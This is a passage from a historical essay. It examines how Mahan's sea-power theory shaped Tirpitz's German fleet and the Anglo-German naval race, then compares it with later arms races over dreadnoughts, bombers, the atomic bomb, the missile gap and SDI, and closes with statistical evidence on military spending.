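Yet in 1895 Wilhelm asked the Reichstag, the German parliament, for 36 cruisers. Cruisers were used to show the flag in distant waters and to raid trade, and Mahan had said that raiding trade could not decide a war. Hobson concludes that Wilhelm wanted more ships and did not much mind which kind. Neither Wilhelm nor Mahan persuaded the Reichstag, which paid for only four. If the test is whether the people who controlled the budget had accepted Mahan's narrative, Germany did not meet it in 1895.

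The German Navy League, a mass organisation that campaigned for the fleet, was founded in April 1898, after the Reichstag had passed the first navy law, though it is sometimes credited with changing their minds. Officials had run the campaign for that law themselves. The League, with money from heavy industry, helped to popularise the much larger programme of 1900, and by 1914 it had over a million members, including those of affiliated societies. By about 1905 some of its leaders were demanding that ships be built faster than the head of the navy thought prudent. Snyder's account of ideologies that outgrow their sponsors fits this episode well.

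### Tirpitz before and after Mahan

Alfred Tirpitz had spent twelve years developing torpedo warfare before he became chief of staff of the German navy's High Command in 1892. In 1897 he became state secretary of the Imperial Navy Office, which designed and paid for ships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Tirpitz Technique* (1939), his first principle at the High Command was that all tactics should centre on battle. This principle resembles Mahan's thinking, and many accounts treat it as borrowed from him.

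Hobson shows that the German navy's belief in decisive battle was much older than Mahan's theory. Tirpitz wrote in 1871, and again in 1877, that the only goal of a battle on the open sea was to annihilate the enemy. In 1891 he urged the navy to direct all its efforts towards a decisive battle, without using the terms "sea power" or "command of the sea". Hobson traces the idea to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war on land. Alfred Stenzel had been teaching at the German naval academy since 1875, and his theory of naval warfare consisted largely of passages from Clausewitz with crews and ships in place of soldiers. The navy was young and had no great battles of its own to draw on, and it had copied the army that had just unified the country.

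Tirpitz already had a strategic doctrine, which he set out in detail in Service Memorandum IX in 1894. He reasoned that a weaker fleet could always refuse battle and stay in harbour, so an attacking fleet had to be at least a third stronger than its opponent. France and Russia became allies that year, and Germany needed to be able to deal with the French northern fleet or the Russian Baltic fleet before they combined. On this basis, he proposed 17 battleships.

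In the same memorandum, Tirpitz also argued that a battle fleet brings a nation economic advantages even in peacetime, because it supports trade, industry, fishing and colonies. This argument has no logical connection with the first. Hobson takes these passages as proof that Tirpitz had read Mahan by then, although Tirpitz does not name him.

The second argument soon took over. The Navy Office ignored the High Command's military case, and Tirpitz asked for a transfer. When he got another hearing in the winter of 1895–96, he told Wilhelm that even the strongest sea power would be more accommodating if Germany had two or three well-trained squadrons. In February 1896 he admitted to Albrecht von Stosch, a former head of the navy, that Germany would have no chance in a war with Britain, but complained that German policy lacked any concept of "the political importance of sea power". Stosch had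 long since left office and had no budget to give him, so Tirpitz had little reason to deceive him. His use of the narrative in private with Stosch counts against the view that it was only propaganda. Hobson, though, thinks it pointless to ask how far Tirpitz believed it, since nothing served his career better than believing it.

Germany would probably have built a respectable battle fleet anyway, and the evidence for this is unusually good. In November 1895 the High Command asked for 12 new battleships and three armoured cruisers, with France and Russia in mind. In April 1897 Wilhelm ordered a plan for a fleet half the size of the French and Russian fleets combined, and his naval staff produced a very similar programme. In June 1897 Tirpitz, newly back from East Asia, persuaded Wilhelm to direct the fleet against Britain instead.

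The navy law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, close to the 17 that Tirpitz had wanted against France and Russia. The law of 1900 doubled the fleet to 38. The idea of a "political" sea power can account for this second fleet, which the older military reasoning cannot.

Even so, a convinced Mahanian could have chosen differently. Curt von Maltzahn, a boyhood friend of Tirpitz's who taught strategy at the naval academy, also believed in sea power and in eventually building a fleet against Britain. He wanted to start with cruisers overseas to help German trade grow, and to enlarge the battle fleet at home as trade grew. Hobson suggests that this plan would have satisfied Wilhelm and the nationalists for a while and delayed open rivalry with Britain.

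### The risk theory

According to the preamble to the law of 1900, Germany needed a fleet strong enough that the greatest naval power would lose its position in the world by destroying it. The fleet could therefore be smaller than Britain's. This reasoning became known as the risk theory.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Britain has 90 battleships, Germany has 60, and France and Russia have 50 between them. Britain can beat Germany, but if it loses 45 ships doing so, it will have fewer left than France and Russia combined. Knowing this, a British government would avoid a war with Germany and might make concessions to it over colonies and trade. Tirpitz was therefore asking for a navy that could inflict heavy enough losses even in defeat, whereas Mahan wanted one that could win the decisive battle.

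The argument depends on France and Russia remaining hostile to Britain, but Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and in between Japan destroyed much of the Russian fleet. After that, Britain could have lost many ships to Germany without facing another enemy ready to take advantage.

Hobson shows that the theory was also inconsistent with Tirpitz's own work. His rule of 1894 was that an attacker needed a third more ships than its opponent. Against 60 German ships, Britain therefore needed only 80 to win or to shut the Germans in port. Tirpitz hoped for a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, which would have left Britain with 90 ships, ten more than it needed.

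Britain could cut Germany off from the Atlantic without attacking, because the British Isles lie across Germany's routes to it. The Royal Navy could close the Channel and the waters north of Scotland and wait there. Tirpitz had noticed this problem by June 1897, when he wrote in notes for an audience with Wilhelm that France could cut off two-thirds to three-quarters of Germany's imports in this way without much loss. He added, "But this is not my business." Mahan pointed out Germany's bad position in 1902. He had also written that a navy grows naturally out of peaceful shipping, except in a state with aggressive tendencies, which keeps one as a branch of its military. The Past's *War Classics* applies this remark to Tirpitz's fleet. By 1909 Mahan was warning American readers about the battleships that his German admirers were building.

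### Two navies and one race

A. J. P. Taylor's estimates of military spending, from *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe* (1954), show when the race took place. They are in millions of pounds, rounded.

| | 1890 | 1900 | 1910 | 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **British navy** | 14 | 29 | 40 | 47 |
| **German navy** | 5 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| **German army** | 24 | 34 | 41 | 88 |

British naval spending doubled in the 1890s, when Britain was competing with France and Russia. Germany's naval spending rose by only about £3 million that decade, so Britain was not yet racing Germany. From 1900 to 1910, German naval spending nearly tripled.

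British ministers took little notice of Germany's 1898 navy law, but the 1900 law worried them. In 1902 Lord Selborne, the minister responsible for the navy, told the cabinet that Germany was building with a war against Britain in mind. From 1904 Admiral John Fisher, the new professional head of the navy, brought most of its strength back to home waters. In 1906 he launched HMS Dreadnought, which carried so many heavy guns that a leading naval annual rated it equal to two or three ordinary battleships. Any navy that wanted to stay in the first rank now had to buy the new type, and Britain's large lead in older ships was worth less.

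Germany was plainly responding to Britain in the type of ship it chose to build. Tirpitz had decided to follow Britain by the autumn of 1905, after reports from his attaché in London. He didn't consult the chancellor, the treasury or the foreign ministry. His 1906 bill raised spending by 35 per cent over the 1900 law, and it passed easily because a quarrel with Britain and France over Morocco had angered the German public.

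Tirpitz set his target for the German fleet relative to the British fleet, but the number of ships Germany built each year followed his own timetable. In December 1907 the British Admiralty proposed to order only two large ships in the coming year, and the Liberal government was glad to have the money for social reform. If Germany's rate of building had depended on Britain's, it should have slowed. Instead, in March 1908 Tirpitz had the Reichstag raise it from three large ships a year to four. He had long wanted a fixed annual rate, with automatic replacement of old ships, so that he would no longer depend on a majority in parliament.

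Britain's shipbuilding followed Germany's much more closely. After the German naval law of 1908, the Admiralty dropped its modest plan and asked for at least six dreadnoughts. That autumn a British attaché reported that Germany had started an extra battleship. In fact a shipbuilder in Danzig had asked for an order early to avoid laying off workers. But the report added to suspicions that Germany was building faster than it admitted, and in early 1909 the public panicked. The Conservatives, the British Navy League and the arms industry demanded eight ships, while David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill resisted in cabinet because of the cost. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, settled on four at once and four more if they proved necessary, and Britain eventually built all eight.

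The 1909 panic was partly a response to German ships that did not exist. Churchill wrote after the war that the Admiralty's forecasts for 1912 had been wrong, though he thought its supporters had understood the larger danger better than he had. But the German programme was real, and Britain would have had to respond in some way. Exaggerating the threat probably had more effect on how many ships Parliament voted for in 1909, and how angrily, than on whether Britain would compete.

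In 1912 Churchill, by then running the navy, explicitly tied British shipbuilding to Germany's. He promised that Britain would keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany under the existing German navy law, and would lay down two ships for every one Germany added beyond that law. By Tirpitz's rule of 1894, the 60 per cent margin alone was nearly twice what Britain needed. When war began in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers and Germany had 17, though some counts give Germany as many as 22.

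### Why Germany turned back to its army

By then the race was largely over. German naval spending rose by less than a tenth between 1910 and 1914, while spending on the army more than doubled. The most obvious reason is that Russia's army, weak since its defeat by Japan in 1905 and the revolution that followed, was recovering. In the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, Russia's friends also drove Germany's friend Turkey out of most of its territory in Europe. The German government expected to fight on two fronts, so it wanted more soldiers.

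Tirpitz got the navy laws of 1906 and 1908 through when Russia, after its defeat by Japan, was too weak to threaten Germany. The lack of an urgent danger on land may have helped these laws pass more than the attraction of sea power did. The law of 1900 needs another explanation, because it passed before Russia's defeat.

Germany was also running out of money. The national debt doubled between 1900 and 1908, and the Reichstag resisted new taxes. Bernhard von Bülow, the chancellor, began to doubt whether Germany could afford both the largest army and the second-largest navy in Europe, and he saw that the fleet was isolating the country. Tirpitz replied that Germany had already invested too much to stop, and that the parties and societies that had supported the fleet might turn on a government that gave it up. Bülow resigned in 1909. His successor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, offered Britain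 naval superiority in 1912 in return for a promise of neutrality. Britain declined because it already had superiority and did not want to limit its freedom to act.

The doctrine still had its admirers. Wilhelm loved battleships, Tirpitz was still in office, and the Navy League was as large as ever. In 1912, after the law's four-a-year period ran out, Tirpitz tried to restore his rate of three ships a year and got only part of what he wanted. The doctrine's supporters could get more ships when there was money that the army did not urgently need, but once Russia had recovered, the army's needs came first.

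### The historians' quarrel

Historians who disagree about the German fleet mostly accept the same events but differ over whose motives mattered. Ganz, in *Colonial Policy and the Imperial German Navy*, calls it a moot point whether the fleet was a deterrent or a tool for an eventual war, since German warships were in any case making belligerent appearances at trouble spots from Samoa to South Africa.

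In 1930, Eckart Kehr attributed Germany's naval build-up to domestic politics. Industrialists wanted naval contracts and foreign markets, landowners wanted tariffs on grain, and both feared the socialists, so they backed each other's demands. A fleet could also bring national triumphs that might win workers over. Kehr explained the timidity of the risk theory in the same way, by arguing that the ruling classes needed successes abroad but could not risk losing their position in a war. Volker Berghahn built on this in 1971, interpreting Tirpitz's programme as a long-term plan to protect the monarchy from parliament.

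The best quotation for the claim that Tirpitz built the fleet to fight socialism comes from Tirpitz himself, who wrote that it would be a "strong palliative against educated and uneducated Social Democrats". Hobson objects that Tirpitz used this argument only in the winter of 1895–96, when he was looking for anything that might revive his career. He may well have taken it from Mahan, who had described national rivalry in 1894 as an antidote to what was bad in socialism. This is a good objection to the claim about Tirpitz's motives, but a weaker one to Kehr's account of why the Reichstag voted for the fleet, because parties can trade support for a fleet for support for a tariff whatever the admiral's motives are.

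Paul Kennedy gave more weight to the rivalry between Britain and Germany. German industry was catching up with Britain's, many Germans wanted an empire to match, and Britain wanted to keep what it had. This explains why there was friction between them before Germany built its fleet. But the United States overtook Britain in industry and built battleships too, and Britain chose to stay on good terms with it. Distance explains part of the difference, since a German fleet in the North Sea could threaten London, unlike an American one. That makes Germany's decision to build a North Sea fleet more important, and rivalry alone did not dictate that decision.

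Kennedy also went through the captured German naval archives and asked how the fleet was supposed to extract concessions in peacetime, for example whether it would sail nearer to Britain whenever there was a quarrel over a colony. He found no sensible answer and suspected that Tirpitz hoped to outbuild Britain in the end. A fleet larger than Britain's would at least have made military sense, but in 1905 Tirpitz thought Britain might strike first if he even announced a fleet of 50 or 60 battleships.

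Hobson takes these absurdities as evidence that the navy's leaders at least half believed in a kind of sea power that worked in peacetime whatever the balance of ships, so that each new battleship would add to Germany's influence even if the fleet could never win. He thinks this belief appealed to the navy because it wanted money and importance, and that Wilhelm's personal power and the public's appetite for empire made it possible to act on the belief. Dirk Bönker's *Militarism in a Global Age* (2012) compares German and American naval officers and finds much the same ambitions in both, which counts against explanations that rely on something peculiar to Germany.

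A reviewer of Hobson's later book in the online journal Connections agrees that German navalism was less exceptional than Berghahn had claimed, but thinks Hobson exaggerates the break between a rational naval strategy and an irrational ideology. Tirpitz and Maltzahn saw no such break in their own thinking. The reviewer also complains that Hobson never explains why the ideology seemed plausible to the people who held it. This gap matters because an institution's interest in a belief doesn't explain why outsiders would accept it.

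In 2010 the political scientist Michelle Murray offered one possible reason, which was that Germany wanted other states to recognise it as a world power, and world powers had battle fleets. If so, the fleet could serve its purpose without a workable plan for using it, which would explain much that Kennedy found baffling. Murray's explanation is more compatible with Hobson's than either is with Kehr's. A state that wants higher rank still has to decide what gives rank. Around 1890 the candidates included colonies or a large army, which Germany already had, but Mahan told Germany that battleships gave a state its rank.

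### What the theory added

On the amplifier hypothesis, Germany without Mahan would probably still have had something like the fleet of 1898, and would have planned to use it against France and Russia. His influence is most visible in the change of target to Britain in 1897 and in the 1900 law that doubled the planned fleet. Even that law was not due to Mahan alone. Tirpitz finished the plan for it before the Boer War began, but he needed German anger at that war, and at Britain's seizure of a German steamer, to get the votes.

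Another theory might also have served as well. Nationalists such as the historian Heinrich von Treitschke, whom Tirpitz admired, were already preaching hostility to Britain, and a navy that wanted to grow would have found some reason to. Mahan's theory had the advantage of coming from a foreign scholar. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's claim that reading him "conditioned in part" the decision to challenge Britain is about right.

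Mahan explains very little of what Britain did. By 1900 its people got 58 per cent of their calories from overseas, so the British government would have built more battleships in response to Germany's even if it had never heard of him.

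## What do other arms races show about belief and rivalry?

Brazil had much less reason than Britain to buy dreadnoughts. Its likely opponents, Argentina and Chile, had ended their naval race with each other by treaty in 1902, and neither had a dreadnought. Yet Brazil laid down its first in April 1907, three months before Germany did.

### Dreadnoughts in South America

In 1904 the Brazilian legislature voted a large sum to rebuild the navy. Coffee and rubber exports had made the country richer, and the programme's supporters argued that Brazil needed a strong fleet to become an international power and to catch up with Argentina and Chile. They first planned to buy smaller battleships, which would probably have been enough to catch up with those two countries. After HMS Dreadnought appeared in 1906, they switched the money to three dreadnoughts, to be built in British yards. Newspapers abroad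 found the order so hard to explain that some guessed Brazil was buying on behalf of a great power.

Argentine politicians feared that even one of Brazil's new battleships could destroy their whole fleet. In 1910 Argentina ordered two battleships from American yards, each about 27,500 tons, compared with 19,000 for Brazil's Minas Geraes. Chile ordered a ship with even bigger guns, and in 1911 Brazil began a larger third ship of its own, the Rio de Janeiro. Argentina prepared to buy a third ship if Brazil finished the Rio de Janeiro. Each government was now adjusting its orders in response to the others', so this was an arms race even by a strict definition.

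The desire for rank explains Brazil's choice of ship better than fear does, but fear explains Argentina's reply well enough, because a weapon bought to impress the world can still threaten a neighbour.

Brazil was also poorly prepared to use what it had bought. In November 1910 the crews of its two new dreadnoughts mutinied, mainly over flogging, and threatened to shell the capital. Rubber prices then fell, relations with Argentina improved, and in 1913 Brazil sold the unfinished Rio de Janeiro to the Ottoman Empire, so Argentina no longer needed a third ship. Britain took over the Chilean ship during the First World War and sold it back in 1920. The South American dreadnoughts never fought each other. The clearest winners were the British and American shipbuilders, and the US government had lobbied hard for the Argentine contract.

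### The bomber between the wars

After the First World War, the Italian officer Giulio Douhet argued for bombers much as Mahan had for battleships. In *The Command of the Air* (1921), he wrote that the sky was too large for fighters to guard, so no defence could stop a bomber force. He believed the side that first destroyed its enemy's airfields could then bomb the enemy's cities until the population demanded peace. He therefore wanted states to spend heavily on bombers and very little on defence against them.

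The best-known statement of the belief that bombers could not be stopped came in November 1932, when Stanley Baldwin, a leading member of the British government, told parliament that "the bomber will always get through". He was speaking about disarmament, and Britain was seeking an international agreement to limit bombing. Someone who thought bombers were unstoppable could reasonably conclude that every country should give them up.

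Then Hitler came to power and took Germany out of the disarmament talks. In 1934 Baldwin promised that Britain would not be inferior in the air to any country within striking distance, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) began a series of expansion plans that favoured bombers. British beliefs about bombers had hardly changed, but the probability that Germany would hold back, p in the game described earlier, had fallen.

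Germany was building an air force quickly, but mainly for war on the continent. In 1935 Hitler falsely told British ministers that he had already reached parity with Britain in the air. In 1937 Germany abandoned its first four-engined bombers. The following year a German air force study concluded that a decisive air campaign against Britain was beyond the force's means. Its bombers would have had to fly from Germany, too far for fighters to escort them.

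The British and French governments didn't know this. British planners estimated in 1937 that sixty days of bombing might kill 600,000 people, about ten times the number of British civilians that German bombing killed in the entire war. The head of the French air force returned from a carefully staged visit to Germany in 1938 convinced that his own force would last about two weeks. Ministers feared bombing when they gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia that September, though they also had weak armies and publics that did not want war. Germany gained most from the exaggeration of its air power.

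The RAF gained too, because its independence from the army and navy rested largely on the claim that bombing could win wars. But the doctrine lost some of its influence over the budget before the war began. In December 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister coordinating defence, proposed giving priority to fighters over bombers, against the air staff's wishes. Fighters were cheaper, and radar, under development in Britain since 1935, could direct them to incoming raids. The RAF used those fighters to win the Battle of Britain in 1940.

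Britain would have had to rearm against Hitler even without Douhet's theory that bombers were unstoppable. The theory had more influence on which aircraft Britain bought first, and on how frightened its ministers were when they negotiated, than on the decision to rearm.

### The bomb Germany did not build

The scientists who urged the American government to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt privately in 1939, so they were not trying to impress the public. Their fear was reasonable, because two chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the year before. The American programme that followed, the Manhattan Project, began in earnest in 1942.

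In June of that year the German leadership decided against a crash programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), its armaments chief and physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the labour and materials for other weapons. The American and German governments had made opposite choices within months of each other, and America was now racing a state that had dropped out.

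The article accepts that the scientists were right to press ahead, given how little they knew. Even a small chance of a Nazi monopoly was worth a great deal to prevent, and the project took only about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944. It is harder to explain by the German threat why the work continued once the evidence improved. In November 1944 American investigators in newly liberated Strasbourg found German papers showing that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory soon afterwards because the reason for the work had gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place in July.

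By then the project had other purposes. America was still fighting Japan, and its planners had discussed a Japanese fleet as a possible first target as early as May 1943. Some officials expected the bomb to give them more leverage with the Soviet Union. The money spent was also a reason to continue. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that a project costing nearly $2 billion would face relentless criticism if it failed. Tirpitz had similarly defended his fleet by pointing to what Germany had already invested. In Snyder's account of great-power expansion, interest groups invent a belief and then come to hold it sincerely. Here the sincere belief came first, and the organisation built because of it could continue without it.

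The project also helped start a race with the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb in secret. Stalin approved a modest programme and made it urgent after Hiroshima. Soviet spies had copied American designs, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the one dropped on Nagasaki. The Bulletin article points out that the Soviet Union could not have built its own so quickly without an American project to steal from. But physicists everywhere knew about fission by 1939, so a bomb would probably have appeared within a decade or two even without the mistaken fear of Germany, which affected when it was built and who had it first.

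### Counting Soviet bombers and missiles

At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviet air force flew the same few heavy bombers past the spectators more than once. American observers mistook them for a much larger fleet, and the resulting fear of a "bomber gap" helped the US Air Force expand its own fleet, which peaked at more than 2,500 bombers. By 1960, U-2 spy flights had shown that the gap did not exist.

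Meanwhile Americans had begun to worry about missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The government wasn't surprised, and President Eisenhower saw no space race to win. But Ryan and Keeley recount in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that his calm convinced neither the press nor the public. Americans still speak of a "Sputnik moment" when a rival shows off a new technology, as they did with the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2025.

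The intelligence agencies contributed alarming numbers in a 1958 estimate, since published by the US State Department as *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. They judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 operational ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. But these figures described industrial capacity, and a footnote explains that the analysts had picked them arbitrarily and were not estimating probable stockpiles. The agencies had evidence of four to six test flights and no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to produce or deploy the missile, but they believed that Soviet planners wanted a sizeable force as soon as practicable.

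By 1960 the agencies were forecasting actual deployments, and their forecasts differed by a factor of four. The table shows how many Soviet ICBMs they expected to be ready on launchers. The 1960 forecasts come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the other figures come from later intelligence estimates.

| | 1961 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| **Air Force forecast, 1960** | 200 | 700 |
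| **CIA forecast, 1960** | 150 | 400 |
| **Army and Navy forecast, 1960** | 50 | 200 |
| **Joint estimate, September 1961** | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| **Joint estimate for October 1963** | – | 105–120 |

The highest forecast came from the service that would operate most of the new American missiles and whose bomber bases Soviet missiles would threaten. The lowest, which was also the closest to the truth, came from the services that competed with it for money. This doesn't prove bad faith, since people can sincerely believe whatever suits their organisation when evidence is thin.

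John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, an intelligence analyst's memoir, recalls press reports of hundreds of operational Soviet launchers when the United States supposedly had none. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argued that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. This suited the agency, but the 1958 footnote gives it some support, because the analysts had stated a limit on their numbers that rarely came up in public debate.

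Spy satellites and better human sources largely settled whether the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles. In September 1961, in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10–25 launchers, although the Air Force still argued for about 50. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser at the time, later said the Soviets had four missiles and the United States about forty. Both the agencies' estimate and Ellsberg's figure put the United States ahead.

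The Soviet Union had found its first ICBM too cumbersome to deploy widely and was waiting for a better one. It had instead built 250–300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, aimed mostly at Europe. But its propaganda had encouraged the belief that it had a large ICBM force. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, gained prestige from this supposed force until the Kennedy administration publicly corrected the figures in October 1961.

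Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. The administration still enlarged the missile programme, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs. Belief in a Soviet lead can hardly explain the later orders. But the missile-gap scare had left behind factories, Air Force plans and campaign promises that made a small force hard to defend in Congress. McNamara admitted in 1967 that the United States had built more missiles than it needed, as insurance against a Soviet build-up that had not come when expected.

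### How the Soviet Union responded

McNamara thought the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to America's, and the dates give some support for this. A later estimate in the US State Department's collection describes 1962 as a year of reappraisal in the Soviet missile programme, soon after Washington revealed its lead. That autumn Khrushchev put medium-range missiles in Cuba, a cheap way to reach American targets without ICBMs, but had to withdraw them. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,527 ICBM launchers, more than twelve times as many as nine years earlier.

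But Soviet construction was already under way. American analysts had identified 18 Soviet ICBM complexes by late 1963, and work on all of them had begun before December 1961. The complexes were designed to hold about 220 launchers, far more than the token force of 1961. So Soviet leaders had decided on a substantial force before they could have seen much of Kennedy's buildup, though they had already seen Eisenhower's bombers and first missiles.

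The 1970s fit McNamara's view less well. American ICBM numbers levelled off in 1967, but the Soviet Union passed them and kept building. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who denied that the United States had started the race, and Colin Gray, who traced arms competitions to each nation's particular circumstances. Wohlstetter also found that American officials overestimated Soviet missile numbers around 1960, then repeatedly underestimated them over the following decade. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues against the idea that rivals would reciprocate American restraint.

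Missile counts overstate the contrast because, from 1970, the United States kept adding weapons without adding launchers by putting several warheads on each of many missiles. Comparing current arsenals also leaves out the Soviet leaders' memory of the Cuban missile crisis. They probably reacted to American power in general by resolving never to be so inferior again, and then built at a pace set by their own industry. Belief in a missile gap thus enlarged an unneeded American lead, which strengthened the Soviet resolve but did not create it.

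### Star Wars without a matching Soviet programme

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which opponents called Star Wars, was meant to use America's lead in technology to make the Soviet Union's main weapon obsolete. If Soviet leaders had believed that such a defence would make nuclear missiles obsolete, one might have expected them to start building their own.

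Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defence industry. In the third quarter of 1983, the commission that oversaw weapons programmes held about twenty meetings, and none dealt with SDI. A panel of scientists and officials then concluded that even prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet Union had tried for years to build a laser that could stop warheads and had given up in 1978.

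The Soviet arms industry was keener than the scientists. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. On paper they looked like an attempt to match the Americans, but most of the projects already existed. One programme included the Mir space station and navigation satellites, probably because the ministry in charge wanted more dependable funding for them. American talk of a decisive technology had given the arms industry another argument for plans it already had.

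Skif, a space-based laser weapon project dating from 1976, shows how weak the commitment was. The 1985 decision sped it up, although it still had no suitable laser. By early 1987 officials had cancelled most of the weapon-related experiments on its test craft because the experiments could embarrass Soviet negotiators in arms talks. The craft failed to reach orbit that May, and work had stopped by September.

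Moscow looked for a cheaper answer instead. In October 1986, two days after a summit with Reagan at Reykjavik had broken down over missile defence, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat the American system. The military and industry proposed missile engines that burned out sooner, decoys, missiles that rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot, and weapons against American satellites. The missile measures remained contingency plans, but an improved anti-satellite system entered service in 1991 and some of the research contributed to later Russian missiles.

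The Soviet Union did copy one American weapon, though it was not part of SDI. In November 1984, two weeks after the second American test of an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter aircraft, it ordered one of its own. Soviet officials seem to have responded faster to a weapon already being tested than to a speech about defenses for the next century.

Why the Soviet Union did not match SDI remains disputed. SDI's defenders argue that it drew Soviet leaders into a contest they could not afford, which pushed them into concessions and eventually defeat. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, believes it played some part in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig disagrees with the defenders because the most expensive Soviet projects were older than SDI, most of the new ones never got past the design stage, and the burden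 of military spending did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988, after the main decisions. He thinks SDI delayed arms control by making the Soviet side refuse deep missile cuts until the dispute over missile defence was settled.

Podvig has the better evidence on spending. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* observes that much of the earlier literature relied on American sources, so its accounts of Soviet reasoning were guesses. But papers from the arms bureaucracy are a less certain guide to what Mikhail Gorbachev feared. He made SDI a central issue at two summits, and he may have worried about the technology it would produce even if he never paid to copy it. The outcome is clearer on the narrower question of an arms race. Soviet leaders could ignore the American account of what was decisive because their scientists had told them how to get missiles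 past SDI, and because they wanted an agreement more than their own industry did.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Was the belief accurate? | Was the rival racing? | Who gained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **South American dreadnoughts** | Partly. The ships brought Brazil attention but little security | Not at first, but Argentina and Chile responded | Foreign shipyards | Brazil sold its third ship, and there was no war |
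| **Bombers between the wars** | Right about German hostility, wrong about bombers being unstoppable | Germany was building fast, mainly for a continental war | The RAF, and Hitler's diplomacy | Britain rearmed, then turned to fighters |
| **Atomic bomb** | Right about the weapon, wrong about German progress | Germany was not. The Soviet Union later was | The project's own organisation, and Soviet spies | An American bomb in 1945 and a Soviet one in 1949 |
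| **Missile gap** | No, not in 1957–61 | Slowly at first, then on a very large scale | The Air Force, contractors, Kennedy and, briefly, Khrushchev | A large American lead, then a larger Soviet force |
| **SDI** | No. The promised shield never worked | Not in kind | Arms designers on both sides | No matching shield, and cheaper Soviet countermeasures |

### The races nobody remembers

These five cases are a poor sample because they are famous. Suppose that twenty theories of a decisive weapon circulate in a century and arms races follow four of them. A historian who studies only those four races will find a theory before each one and miss the sixteen theories that no arms race followed.

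The scare over a Soviet atomic-powered bomber had little effect. In December 1958 *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was test-flying one. No such aircraft existed, but the United States had been working on its own for years, and contractors and members of Congress were eager to continue. The scare arose in the same conditions as the missile gap, including a recent Soviet success in space, but Eisenhower resisted a crash programme and Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961. Few people now cite the episode as evidence about arms races.

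Mistakes are also more memorable than sound warnings. The Bulletin article describes two sprints as mistaken, but acknowledges that others were not. A writer arguing the opposite could cite Winston Churchill's warnings about German rearmament in the 1930s, which were right about the danger even though his figures for German aircraft were often too high.

Statistical studies can include countries that are not known for arms races. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2007), in *The Demand for Military Expenditure in Developing Countries*, used data on 98 countries from 1981 to 1997. For 48 of them, they could estimate whether the share of national income spent on the military moved with the total military spending of potential enemies. The share rose with enemies' spending in 19 countries and fell in 5, and in the other 24 the effect could not be distinguished from zero. (A later passage in the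 paper, a preliminary draft, puts the number of clear rises at 24.) Chance would have produced only two or three clear results in each direction, so the link with enemies' spending is real in many countries, but it did not appear in at least half of the 48.

The average effect was also small. When the researchers assumed that all countries reacted alike, a doubling of enemies' spending was associated with a rise of less than 3 per cent in the share of national income a country spent on defence. A country that had spent 3 per cent of its income on defence would then have spent about 3.08 per cent.

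A link of this kind does not by itself establish an arms race. Neighbours may increase their spending together because a nearby civil war threatens them both, which would make theirs a parallel build-up, or they may imitate each other. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler's 2004 study, which Dunne and colleagues summarise, found that neighbours' spending had a large effect and attributed it more to emulation than to threat. That would make Brazil's dreadnoughts less unusual.

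Dunne and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of a rival's spending from the effect of having a rival. They added markers for the beginning and end of hostile relationships, such as the one between Israel and Jordan, which made peace in 1994. For 22 of the 52 markers, spending was clearly higher during the hostile years, and for 10 it was clearly lower. With the markers included, the effect of enemies' spending shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Earlier work on India and Pakistan, often treated as a textbook arms race, had found that each country's spending rose with hostility but not with the other's spending.

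Dunne and colleagues report that attempts to find Richardson's pattern of action and reaction in pairs of rivals have had limited success. Another working paper by Dunne sorted countries by income per head and found no systematic pattern either.

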